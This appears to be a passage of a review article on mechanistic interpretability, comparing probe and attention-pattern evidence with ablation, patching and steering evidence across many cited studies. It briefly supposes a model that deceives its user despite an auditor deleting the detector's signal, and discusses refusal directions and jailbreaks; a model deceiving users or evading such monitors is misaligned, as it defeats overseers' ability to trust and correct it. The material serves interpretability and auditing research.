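# When observational evidence about a component conflicts with intervention evidence

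## The two kinds of evidence and how they can disagree

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets its billions of parameters, and nobody knows in advance what any of them will do. Researchers therefore pick out a *component*, which is any part of the trained network they can study separately (such as an attention head, a neuron, a layer, or a direction in the space of activations), and try to work out what it does.

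*Observational evidence* about a component comes from reading a model's activations or weights without changing its computation. *Intervention evidence* comes from changing the component's activity during a run and measuring what follows. Neuroscientists use much the same two kinds of evidence when they record from a brain area and when they study a lesion. In neural networks, the two kinds of evidence often disagree about the same component.

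Such conflicts matter when auditing a model for unsafe behaviour. Suppose an auditor trains a detector to recognise from activations when the model is about to deceive its user. The auditor then deletes the signal the detector uses, and the model deceives as often as before. The detector may have tracked only a by-product of the deception, or the deletion may have missed a second copy of the signal. Some researchers would decide the question by the intervention result. Others hold that observation can predict behaviour well whatever the intervention shows, and others accept a claim about a component only once evidence from weights, activations and interventions agrees.

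### Reading a network

Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, and updates those vectors layer by layer. The usual way of describing this comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each position in the text has a running sum of vectors, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the sum and adds its own result back in, so that at the end

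h_final = h_start + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

Here h_start is the token's initial vector, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the part of a layer that processes each position separately. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts h_final into logits, one score for every token that could come next. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split a final score into contributions from individual components, apart from the effect of a normalisation step that rescales them all.

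Attention heads move information between positions. For position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i. The weights add up to one, and together they form the head's *attention pattern*. The head then adds to the stream

output_i = W_O · Σ_j (A_ij · W_V · x_j)

where x_j is what the head reads from the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are fixed matrices. Two more matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce the pattern. As Elhage and colleagues point out, where a head draws information from is a separate matter from what it moves and how it writes it. So an attention pattern is thinner evidence than it looks on a plot. A head can put all its weight on somebody's name and write almost nothing, if W_V and W_O happen to shrink that vector to near zero. It can also write the name's negative. To find out without running any text, a researcher multiplies the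 matrices together and inspects the product, which is an example of *weight-based analysis*.

For activations the standard instrument is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property y of the input from an activation h:

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

with g turning the raw score into a prediction. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the property is *decodable*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give reasons for caution. The probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property, and later layers may never use what it finds. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. That catches a probe so flexible that it could learn anything. It leaves open whether the model uses the property.

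A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns, without labels, to rebuild an activation as h ≈ D·z, where D is a large dictionary of directions and only a few entries of z are nonzero. Many of the directions are interpretable, and researchers call them *SAE features*. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally matters to it. By that standard, SAE features are only candidates until a test shows that they matter causally.

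### Changing a network

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the network run. The experimenter must choose a value to put in its place. *Zero ablation* uses zero, *mean ablation* uses the component's average over a dataset, and *resample ablation* uses its value on another input. Zero is the simplest choice but the hardest to defend, because there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as SAE features. Resampled values are ones the component does produce, but they are noisy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found substantial variance between them.

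To ablate a direction w, as opposed to a whole head or layer, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) · w

*Activation patching* is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with its activation on another chosen input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component with its saved value, and checks how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so only components that handle which landmark is named should show an effect. A component that matters equally to both prompts will appear to do nothing.

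The same tool answers two different questions, depending on which way the patch goes. Call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the other one corrupted. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests *necessity*: does the behaviour break? Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests *sufficiency*: does the behaviour come back? Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. Barez and colleagues turn both ideas into scores. With M for the model's performance on the behaviour and S for the components under test,

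necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(intact)

This notion of sufficiency is stricter than the one used in patching. A late component's clean activation depends on the computation of all the clean layers before it, so patching it in may restore the behaviour even if the component cannot produce that behaviour alone.

*Steering* shifts a model's behaviour one way by adding a multiple α of a direction v to the activations h, so that h′ = h + αv. A common choice of v is the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of the unwanted one. The experimenter chooses α, and a large value can take the activation well beyond anything the model produces by itself.

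Any of these interventions may give a *null result*, meaning no measurable change in behaviour. Whether a change is measurable depends on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because accuracy stays the same until some threshold is crossed and so hides partial contributions.

A component's *direct effect* is what it adds directly to the model's output. McGrath and colleagues measure it by passing the component's output straight through the unembedding. Its *total effect* is the change in the model's output when someone alters the component and everything after it responds. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer. When an experimenter ablates it, a later head's contribution rises by 1.4, so the logit drops by only 0.6. It is correct to report both a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.6.

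### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has given the best-known account of why seeing and doing are different sources of knowledge. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. *Association*, written P(y | x), covers what we can learn from an observation, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. *Intervention*, P(y | do(x)), covers what would happen if we acted, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. *Counterfactuals*, P(y_x | x′, y′), look back at a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Information from one level can only answer questions at that level or below. A shop cannot work out from sales records alone what doubling its prices would do, because customers will react to the new price.

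Probes and attention patterns give evidence at Pearl's level of association, and ablation, patching and steering give evidence at his level of intervention. Weights are harder to classify. Reading them changes nothing in the network, so they count as observational evidence, but they are the equations by which the network computes rather than a statistical record, and Pearl's top level requires that kind of knowledge. Pearl remarks that nobody can re-run an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. With a network, one can repeat the same run with a single activation changed.

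### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, which is either 0 or 1, and three units, u1, u2 and u3, that each copy x. The output is max(u2, u3), which always equals x. Unit u1 has an outgoing weight of zero, so nothing downstream depends on it.

A probe on any one of the three units reads x perfectly. When x = 1, zeroing u1 alone leaves the output at max(1, 1) = 1, zeroing u2 alone gives max(0, 1) = 1, and zeroing u3 alone gives max(1, 0) = 1. The units therefore look equally informed under the probe and equally useless under single ablation, even though the output depends only on u2 and u3. Zeroing u2 and u3 together fixes the output at max(0, 0) = 0 for every input.

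| Test | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Output at x = 1 after zeroing this unit alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outgoing weight | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 1 after zeroing the other two units | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at x = 0 after patching in a 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An experimenter who only zeroes units needs the weights or the joint ablation to tell the idle unit from the redundant ones. Patching can also separate them, as the last row shows. Copying a 1 from the x = 1 run into the x = 0 run switches the output on if it goes into u2 or u3, but does nothing in u1. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this pattern for an OR gate, where either input is enough. Tests of necessity on single components miss both inputs, while tests of sufficiency find both. For an AND gate, the results are reversed.

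Philosophers call the situation of u2 and u3 causal overdetermination. According to the definition cited in *Representation in large language models* (2025), an event is overdetermined if it has several causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it. Removing one of them leaves the outcome unchanged, even though it played a causal role. Mueller traces the failure to detect such causes to the idea of causation behind most intervention methods, which is that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. This idea goes back to David Hume and, in its modern form, to David Lewis. Lewis held that such dependence is enough for causation but not required for it. An experimenter who ablates one component at a time and treats every null result as proof that the component played no causal role is in effect requiring dependence, and will systematically miss redundant causes. *Representation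 in large language models* calls such redundancy ubiquitous in neural networks.

The toy network also makes joint ablation look easier than it is in a large model, because anyone can see which two units to remove together. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of them, and testing every pair would still miss a function that three heads share.

### Forms of conflict

In real networks the two kinds of evidence come apart in at least four ways.

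A component can be *readable but without effect*. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do without error. The model divides the image into patches and treats each as a token, and an extra token, called CLS, collects the information for the final answer. In the last layers, a probe can read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the token for a patch that contains a shape, but activation patching on those tokens no longer changes the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention no longer carries information from the patches to the CLS token at this depth, so the count goes unused.

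The two kinds of evidence can also disagree about directions. Hierarchical Reasoning Models are networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used linear probes to decode many task variables from those states on Sudoku, mazes and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but ablating the probes' directions had about as much effect as ablating random ones. Intervening on a whole state had a much larger effect, so the model did use the state, but the probes had not found the directions that carried the computation. A probe can also rely on some features that the model uses and others that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used SAE features to separate the two. Ablating the features that a probe shared with the model flipped the model's output far more often than ablating equally large sets of probe-only or random features.

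A component can be *effective but hard to read*. The middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting model show this too. In one test, the model sees a picture with shapes A and B, and another with A alone. Copying the middle-layer activation at A from the first run into the second changes the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is present in both pictures. A's token must therefore carry some information about the total, although probes recover the count from such tokens only weakly. In further trials, the source picture held three shapes and the target only one of them, and patching that shape's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This suggests that the token holds a rough trace of the count, enough to push the answer in the right direction but too imprecise for a probe that has to name the exact number. The evidence comes from one small model and 20 pairs of pictures, but it is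 enough to show that poor probe accuracy does not make a component irrelevant.

Sometimes the intervention has an *effect of the opposite sign to the reading*. A head attends to the right answer, or carries information about it, which suggests that it promotes that answer, but the model does better when the head is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda report that several studies have found attention heads that consistently lower performance in this way. Elhage and colleagues had already seen hints in the weights of a possible role for some of these heads. They found heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose combined matrix W_O·W_V has large negative eigenvalues, as one would expect of a head that deletes information from the residual stream. Such heads also make it hard to measure how much of an effect has been explained. If three heads each add 2 points to the right answer and a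 fourth subtracts 3, the total is 3, so a researcher who has found only two of the helpful heads will appear to have explained more than the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

Finally, a component can have a *large direct effect but a small ablation effect*. McGrath and colleagues measured both effects for every attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were only weakly correlated outside the late layers. They had expected the ablation effect to be larger, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. They attributed the gap to self-repair, in which later layers make up for part of the loss. Both measurements are accurate,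 since the direct effect describes what the layer contributed in the intact network and the ablation effect describes how the network performs without it.

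## The case for letting interventions decide

Interpretability researchers usually describe components with causal verbs. They say that a head *moves* a name to the end of a sentence, a circuit *computes* a sum, or an SAE feature *controls* whether a model refuses. Some researchers want readers to take these verbs literally. Each verb implies that the model's output depends on the component, and no correlation, however strong, can establish that. When a probe and an ablation conflict, these researchers therefore accept the ablation result.

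Observation is still useful early in an investigation. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of experiments on attention heads, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend using attention plots to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test by changing the heads.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the argument in *Position*. They ask researchers to begin by writing down the *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question. For a probe, the estimand is how well a classifier can read a property from an activation. For an ablation, it is how much changing the activation changes the output. These are different quantities, so measuring the first, even perfectly, does not measure the second. Joshi and colleagues then sort questions by Pearl's three levels and apply his rule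 that evidence from one level cannot settle a question at a higher one.

Their worked example is refusal. Let y be 1 when a model refuses a prompt and 0 when it complies, and let h be the model's activation at some layer. At the level of association, a researcher labels many prompts by their outcome and finds that h predicts y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

She can now say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer could have detected something else, such as a violent topic, that influences both h and the refusal. In that case h would predict refusals very well without contributing to them.

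At the level of intervention, she replaces h with a value h̃ of her own choosing, lets the rest of the network run, and compares

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

If the two differ, changing this layer changes refusals, at least on the prompts she tried. The violent-topic explanation no longer works, because she set h herself and the earlier layers had no influence on it. She still cannot say that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold up against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

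The third level concerns a single case. For example, after a jailbreak has worked on prompt x₀, a researcher wants to find an activation h̃ that would have produced a refusal on that prompt, so that y_{h←h̃}(x₀) = 1. The answer applies only to this run, and to extend it to other prompts, she needs a model of how the parts of the network depend on each other.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in practice, which seems too strict for a neural network. Anyone with the weights can run x₀ again with h changed and see the result. But she can't look up what the change to h altered. It may have been refusal alone, or refusal together with politeness and many other things. Joshi and colleagues themselves list it as an open question when activation patching gives a true counterfactual answer.

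They also concede that an intervention may fail to single out one explanation. Two hypotheses belong to the same *equivalence class* if nothing the researcher has done to the model can tell them apart, so her evidence can identify only the class. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look, weigh and feel the same until someone brings a magnet near them. Similarly, a patching experiment on a set of components S may show that S is enough to shift the output, even though a different set would have worked equally well. A steering vector that reliably produces refusals may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work too.

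The argument therefore supports giving intervention evidence more weight than observational evidence, but it does not guarantee that interventions will settle the question. It is also stronger for positive results than for null ones. If replacing h with h̃ changes the refusal rate, the layer can influence refusals, but a null result covers only one replacement value on one set of prompts. The idle and redundant units of the three-unit network show how little such a result may imply. Letting a null ablation overrule a successful probe requires the further premise that the ablation would have had an effect if the component had been in use.

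Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often researchers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and assigned one level to the method and another to the wording. About half of the claims allow a reading stronger than the method justifies. A typical case is a patching result that the authors describe as finding "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad experiments. Their figure depends on how they graded the verbs. For example, they count "encodes" as a high-level causal claim, though many people who train probes use it to mean only "decodable".

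Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations under which a method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They are replying to a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen proxy tasks rather than by how well it explains a model's internals. Probes built on SAE features have done well on their test data and then failed when the data changed, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to training data that was not enough to identify the right features. They accept looser evidence for exploring a model, but for safety-critical uses they want to know in advance when a method will stop working.

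### The attention debate of 2019

Much of the distrust of observational evidence goes back to an argument about attention in older text classifiers. These classifiers used an LSTM, a recurrent network that read the text word by word in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer used the average to classify the text, for example as a positive or negative film review. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and presented the most heavily weighted words as the reasons for the classification.

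Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the habit of treating attention weights as explanations. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, then the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained models on film reviews, news stories, tweets and hospital records, and on question answering and logical inference tasks.

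For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word, and the other on how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention agreed with gradients at about 0.37 and with deletion at about 0.30. On a task that sorts newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball, both figures were below 0.15. They treat neither gradients nor deletion as the truth, and they admit that the many irrelevant words in a text may lower τ. However, on all but one dataset, gradients and deletion agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, and noise alone would not explain that difference.

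In the second test they held the rest of the model fixed and changed the attention weights α directly. First they shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text. Then they searched for a new set α′ as far from the original as possible:

maximise JSD(α′, α) subject to TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) ≤ ε

JSD and TVD are two standard distances between probability distributions. ŷ and ŷ′ are the predictions before and after the weights are changed, and ε was 0.01 for classification. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that were highest on "was" and barely changed the prediction. Shuffling that review's weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006.

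One exception was a model that identified diabetes from hospital records. When it recognised that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few telltale words indicate the diagnosis. Agreement with gradients on IMDb also rose to about 0.65 with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected the LSTM was the problem. Its vector for "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on the vector is not a large weight on the word.

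In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention ranks the importance of the vectors the attention layer receives, regardless of which words those vectors represent. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to one, and ran the final layer again. The rescaling kept the weighted average from shrinking towards zero, to values that did not occur in training.

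Removing the most attended vector usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is evidence that attention reflects importance. But in models that attend over sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of the test documents. Serrano and Smith attributed this partly to redundancy, since any one of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sport. They therefore removed vectors one at a time, in order of attention, until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. Ordering by attention needed fewer removals than a random order. But in every model with an encoder, a gradient-based order needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights are a noisy predictor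 of importance, which is a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace's title.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead inserted weights that the model might never have produced, choosing them separately for every text. Jain and Wallace had also shown only that other explanations exist, so attention may still provide *an* explanation.

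Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran the checks they thought the original study lacked. They retrained the models with attention fixed at equal weights for every word. On the two news tasks, F1 (a classification accuracy score from 0 to 1) fell by less than 0.01, so the learned weights contributed little there, and changing them could not reveal much. They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. On the diabetes records, attention for patients without the disease varied so much between copies that Jain and Wallace's alternatives no longer looked extreme.

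Next, they trained complete rival models to give the same predictions as the originals with different attention. They succeeded, and the rivals classified as well as the originals, but the rivals' attention patterns could not move as far from the originals' as Jain and Wallace's had for the same change in predictions. Finally, they took attention weights from the LSTMs and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a rival. On one of the two medical tasks, telling acute from chronic anaemia, the rival's weights worked as well as the original's.

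The last experiment shows that trained attention picks out informative words, but it leaves open the causal question of whether the original model's prediction depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the existence of rivals should concern anyone looking for the one faithful account of a model. They think the answer depends on whether one wants a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a *faithful* one, which describes how the model reached its output. Kadem and Zheng take this distinction to show that researchers need interventions. That goes further than Wiegreffe and Pinter did, but it is a fair inference for anyone who wants faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is a stronger objection to a careless version of the pro-intervention view. An intervention also needs a baseline, and an altered state that the model could never reach may be a poor guide to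 how it works.

### Attention in transformers

These results came from small classifiers with a single attention layer, and Serrano and Smith warned that networks with many heads might behave differently. Three papers from 2026 show the same gap in transformers, in different settings.

One of them deals with instructions such as "do not use the word X", which language models sometimes break. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared attention patterns in failures and successes at the moment of decision, in cases where the model was strongly inclined to produce the word. The average share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the share on "do not" was 0.006 in both, so these patterns did not help predict whether the model would obey. The paper calls attention weights a routing signal rather than a direct indicator of what information the model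 uses. The figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide one head that behaves differently.

The second case comes from number theory. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to classify elliptic curves (curves with equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b) by their *rank*. The rank measures roughly how plentiful the equation's rational solutions are, and in this dataset it was always 0 or 1. Each curve was given to the model as a list of 128 numbers. The number at a prime position p reflects how many solutions the equation has modulo p, and the numbers at composite positions are determined by those at prime positions. The models classified about 99 per cent of the curves correctly. Across 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to primes than to composites, as expected if the models had learned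 where the information is.

Konda then patched activations in one representative model between curves of rank 0 and rank 1, one position at a time, over 200 pairs, and scored each patch by the share of the output difference it restored. The most attended position, 11, had an effect below 0.01 and ranked outside the top ten. Position 31, which received almost no attention from the head Konda tabulates, ranked first with 0.034. Position 13, which was also heavily attended, ranked second. Three composites ranked in the top ten despite negligible attention. Konda concludes that attention correctly indicates that primes matter most, but not which primes.

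It is less clear that patching gets the primes right. Even the largest effect is only 3.4 per cent of the gap, and the first two positions are nearly tied. Konda also found that the neuron that best separates the ranks weights the primes almost exactly as a classical formula does, in proportion to log p / p, which gives 11 about twice the weight of 31. One neuron is not the whole model, but its weights are consistent with the attention pattern on 11, where patching found little effect.

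The third case involves TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from labelled example rows in its input. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave it tables in which the target was a·b + c and studied the three heads per layer that combine information across columns. They measured how concentrated each head's attention was by its entropy, scaled from 0 (all attention on one place) to 1 (attention spread evenly). In the first layer, Heads 0 and 2 both scored 0.22. Ablating Head 2 in that layer shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of ablating either of the other heads at any layer, while ablating Head 0 in that layer did almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues infer that a head can attend selectively without being necessary.

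That inference is sound, if unsurprising, since an attention pattern does not show how much a head writes to the residual stream. But the interventions also gave different answers, which is more awkward for the pro-intervention view. Under patching, all three heads restored similar amounts of the correct prediction, and Head 2's effect was strongest at layer 6 rather than the first layer. Head 2's attention was also most concentrated at layer 6, so the attention measure matched the patching result but failed to predict the ablation result. Anyone who lets interventions decide must therefore specify which intervention, and for which question. On a second artificial task, Head 2 again had the largest ablation effect, but at layer 16, and Gupta and colleagues warn against generalising from two datasets.

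### What a probe learned and what the model uses

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label control for overly flexible probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose the real task is to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might get label 12 wherever it appears. Language models don't encode these labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

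Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random labels, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2, a selectivity of 26. The two probes look equally good on accuracy alone. The control also changed a comparison between layers. The probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than the one on its second, 97.2 against 96.6, but the second-layer probe was more selective. The first layer may simply make the word easier to identify, which helps with any labelling, including a random one.

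*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control because it gives each word a single label everywhere, whereas real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The ideal solution to the control task is pure memorisation, so the task may be too unlike language to be a fair comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to test probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by working out the position. The controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper concentrates on beat this control, so they had learned more than position.

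Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an intervention. They train a linear probe W₁ to predict a property from the activation h, then project h onto the directions that W₁ ignores. They train a second probe on what is left, project again, and carry on until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest label:

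h′ = P_k ··· P₂ P₁ h, where W_i P_i = 0

They then let the model make its prediction from h′. If it gets worse, the property was probably in use.

Elazar and colleagues use two controls. Removing many directions may damage the model whatever those directions encode, so they also test removing the same number of random directions. The removal may also take out correlated information, so they give the model the correct label back, retrain the final layer, and check whether performance recovers. They studied BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in blanks. BERT identified 94 per cent of words correctly when its final activations were intact and the words were visible in the input.

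| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removing the property | Words correct after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
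| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the best evidence here for the pro-intervention view. A probe can locate phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet BERT does very slightly better when that information is removed. Parts of speech are also easy to decode, but removing them does serious harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though with six data points only a very strong correlation would have been significant.

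The evidence is stronger for some rows of the table than for others. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing grammatical relations leaves just 30. Removing as many dimensions at random is nearly as destructive, and giving back the correct label restored performance only to 74 per cent. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations as important for prediction, but a five-point difference is weak support. The result for phrase boundaries is also limited. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information in earlier layers and no longer needs it at the end. When they hid the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, removing phrase ends lowered performance by 1.5 points and random removal by 0.4, so the information was slightly useful for this task even though it was not used in the closely related task where the words were visible.

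In Huang and Chang's object-counting vision transformer, probing and patching disagreed in both directions, which is a reason not to rely on either method alone. The CLS token showed a mismatch, as did the tokens for shapes. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with about 90 per cent accuracy, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

It would be hasty to conclude that the model doesn't use the earlier count in the CLS token. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the token at that stage, and if so, later layers may overwrite whatever the experimenter puts in. They don't favor the interventions over the probes, either. Patching shows that a token influences the answer, but they needed probes to find out whether it carries a reliable count or some intermediate signal. In the early layers, for example, patching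 the token of an added shape changed the answer even though probes found almost no information about the total, presumably because the token indicated only that there was a shape in that spot.

A larger comparison comes from Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, who gave each representation one score for reading and another for steering. They looked at relations such as "Paris is part of France" or "a dolphin is a cetacean" in four language models. For each parent concept c, they derived a direction v_c in the space of activations. The *accuracy* score is the share of cases in which the correct parent's direction matches the child's activation best. For the *causality* score, they subtract the true parent's direction, add another's, and count how often the model then prefers the new parent:

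h ← h + β‖h‖ (v_new − v_old)

They apply this edit at every layer, and β sets its strength. Random directions of the same length almost never worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded in 0.14 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for the extracted directions.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B: causality | Qwen3 14B: accuracy | Qwen3 14B: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
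| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In the smaller Llama model, accuracy and causality are both fairly high outside research topics. Qwen3 14B has nearly the same accuracy but much lower causality, especially on organisms. The scores also diverged when Sakata and colleagues derived directions in one domain and tested them in another: accuracy often stayed fairly high while causality fell sharply, sometimes almost to zero. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would expect one set of directions to work in several domains, and would be wrong about their effect on the model's answers.

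Qwen3 14B's low causality score counts against the claim that the model uses the hierarchy through these particular directions. The model must still draw on the hierarchy in some form, because Sakata and colleagues kept only relations that the models could already answer correctly.

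## The case for observation as a predictor of behaviour

Some researchers look inside a model more to predict what it will do than to explain how it works. A company about to release a model, for example, has tested it on a limited set of inputs and needs to predict how it will respond to the others that users type. A reliable sign is enough for prediction, whether or not it is also a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, even though moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

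On this view, failed predictions would discredit a pattern but a null ablation does not, because nobody claimed that the pattern produced the behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of this position in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They want researchers to judge an interpretation by whether it predicts a model's outputs on unseen inputs, as well as by whether it predicts the effect of an intervention. Measuring instruments come with tolerances that tell the user where they may fail, and Li and colleagues would like the same for AI models. The group first made the case in a workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024). *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) shares their aim but concedes that detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge for interpretability.

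### Two rules that agree until the data change

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to read a string of up to 40 brackets and answer true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j characters of a string of length n. A model could solve the task with either of two rules:

equal-count: o(n) = c(n)

nested: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

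The string "(()())" passes both rules and "(()))" fails both. The string "())(" passes equal-count but fails nested, because its third bracket closes a bracket that was never opened. Every training string passed both rules or failed both, so the training data didn't favor either rule. Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new strings like "())(". A model that follows the nested rule labels all of them false, and a model that follows equal-count labels them all true.

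The 270 models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Each combination had 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 scored at least 99 per cent on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 answered true every time, and 28 answered false at least 90 per cent of the time. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have done so on familiar strings, where that shortcut mislabels half of the false examples, so it determined their answers only when the data changed.

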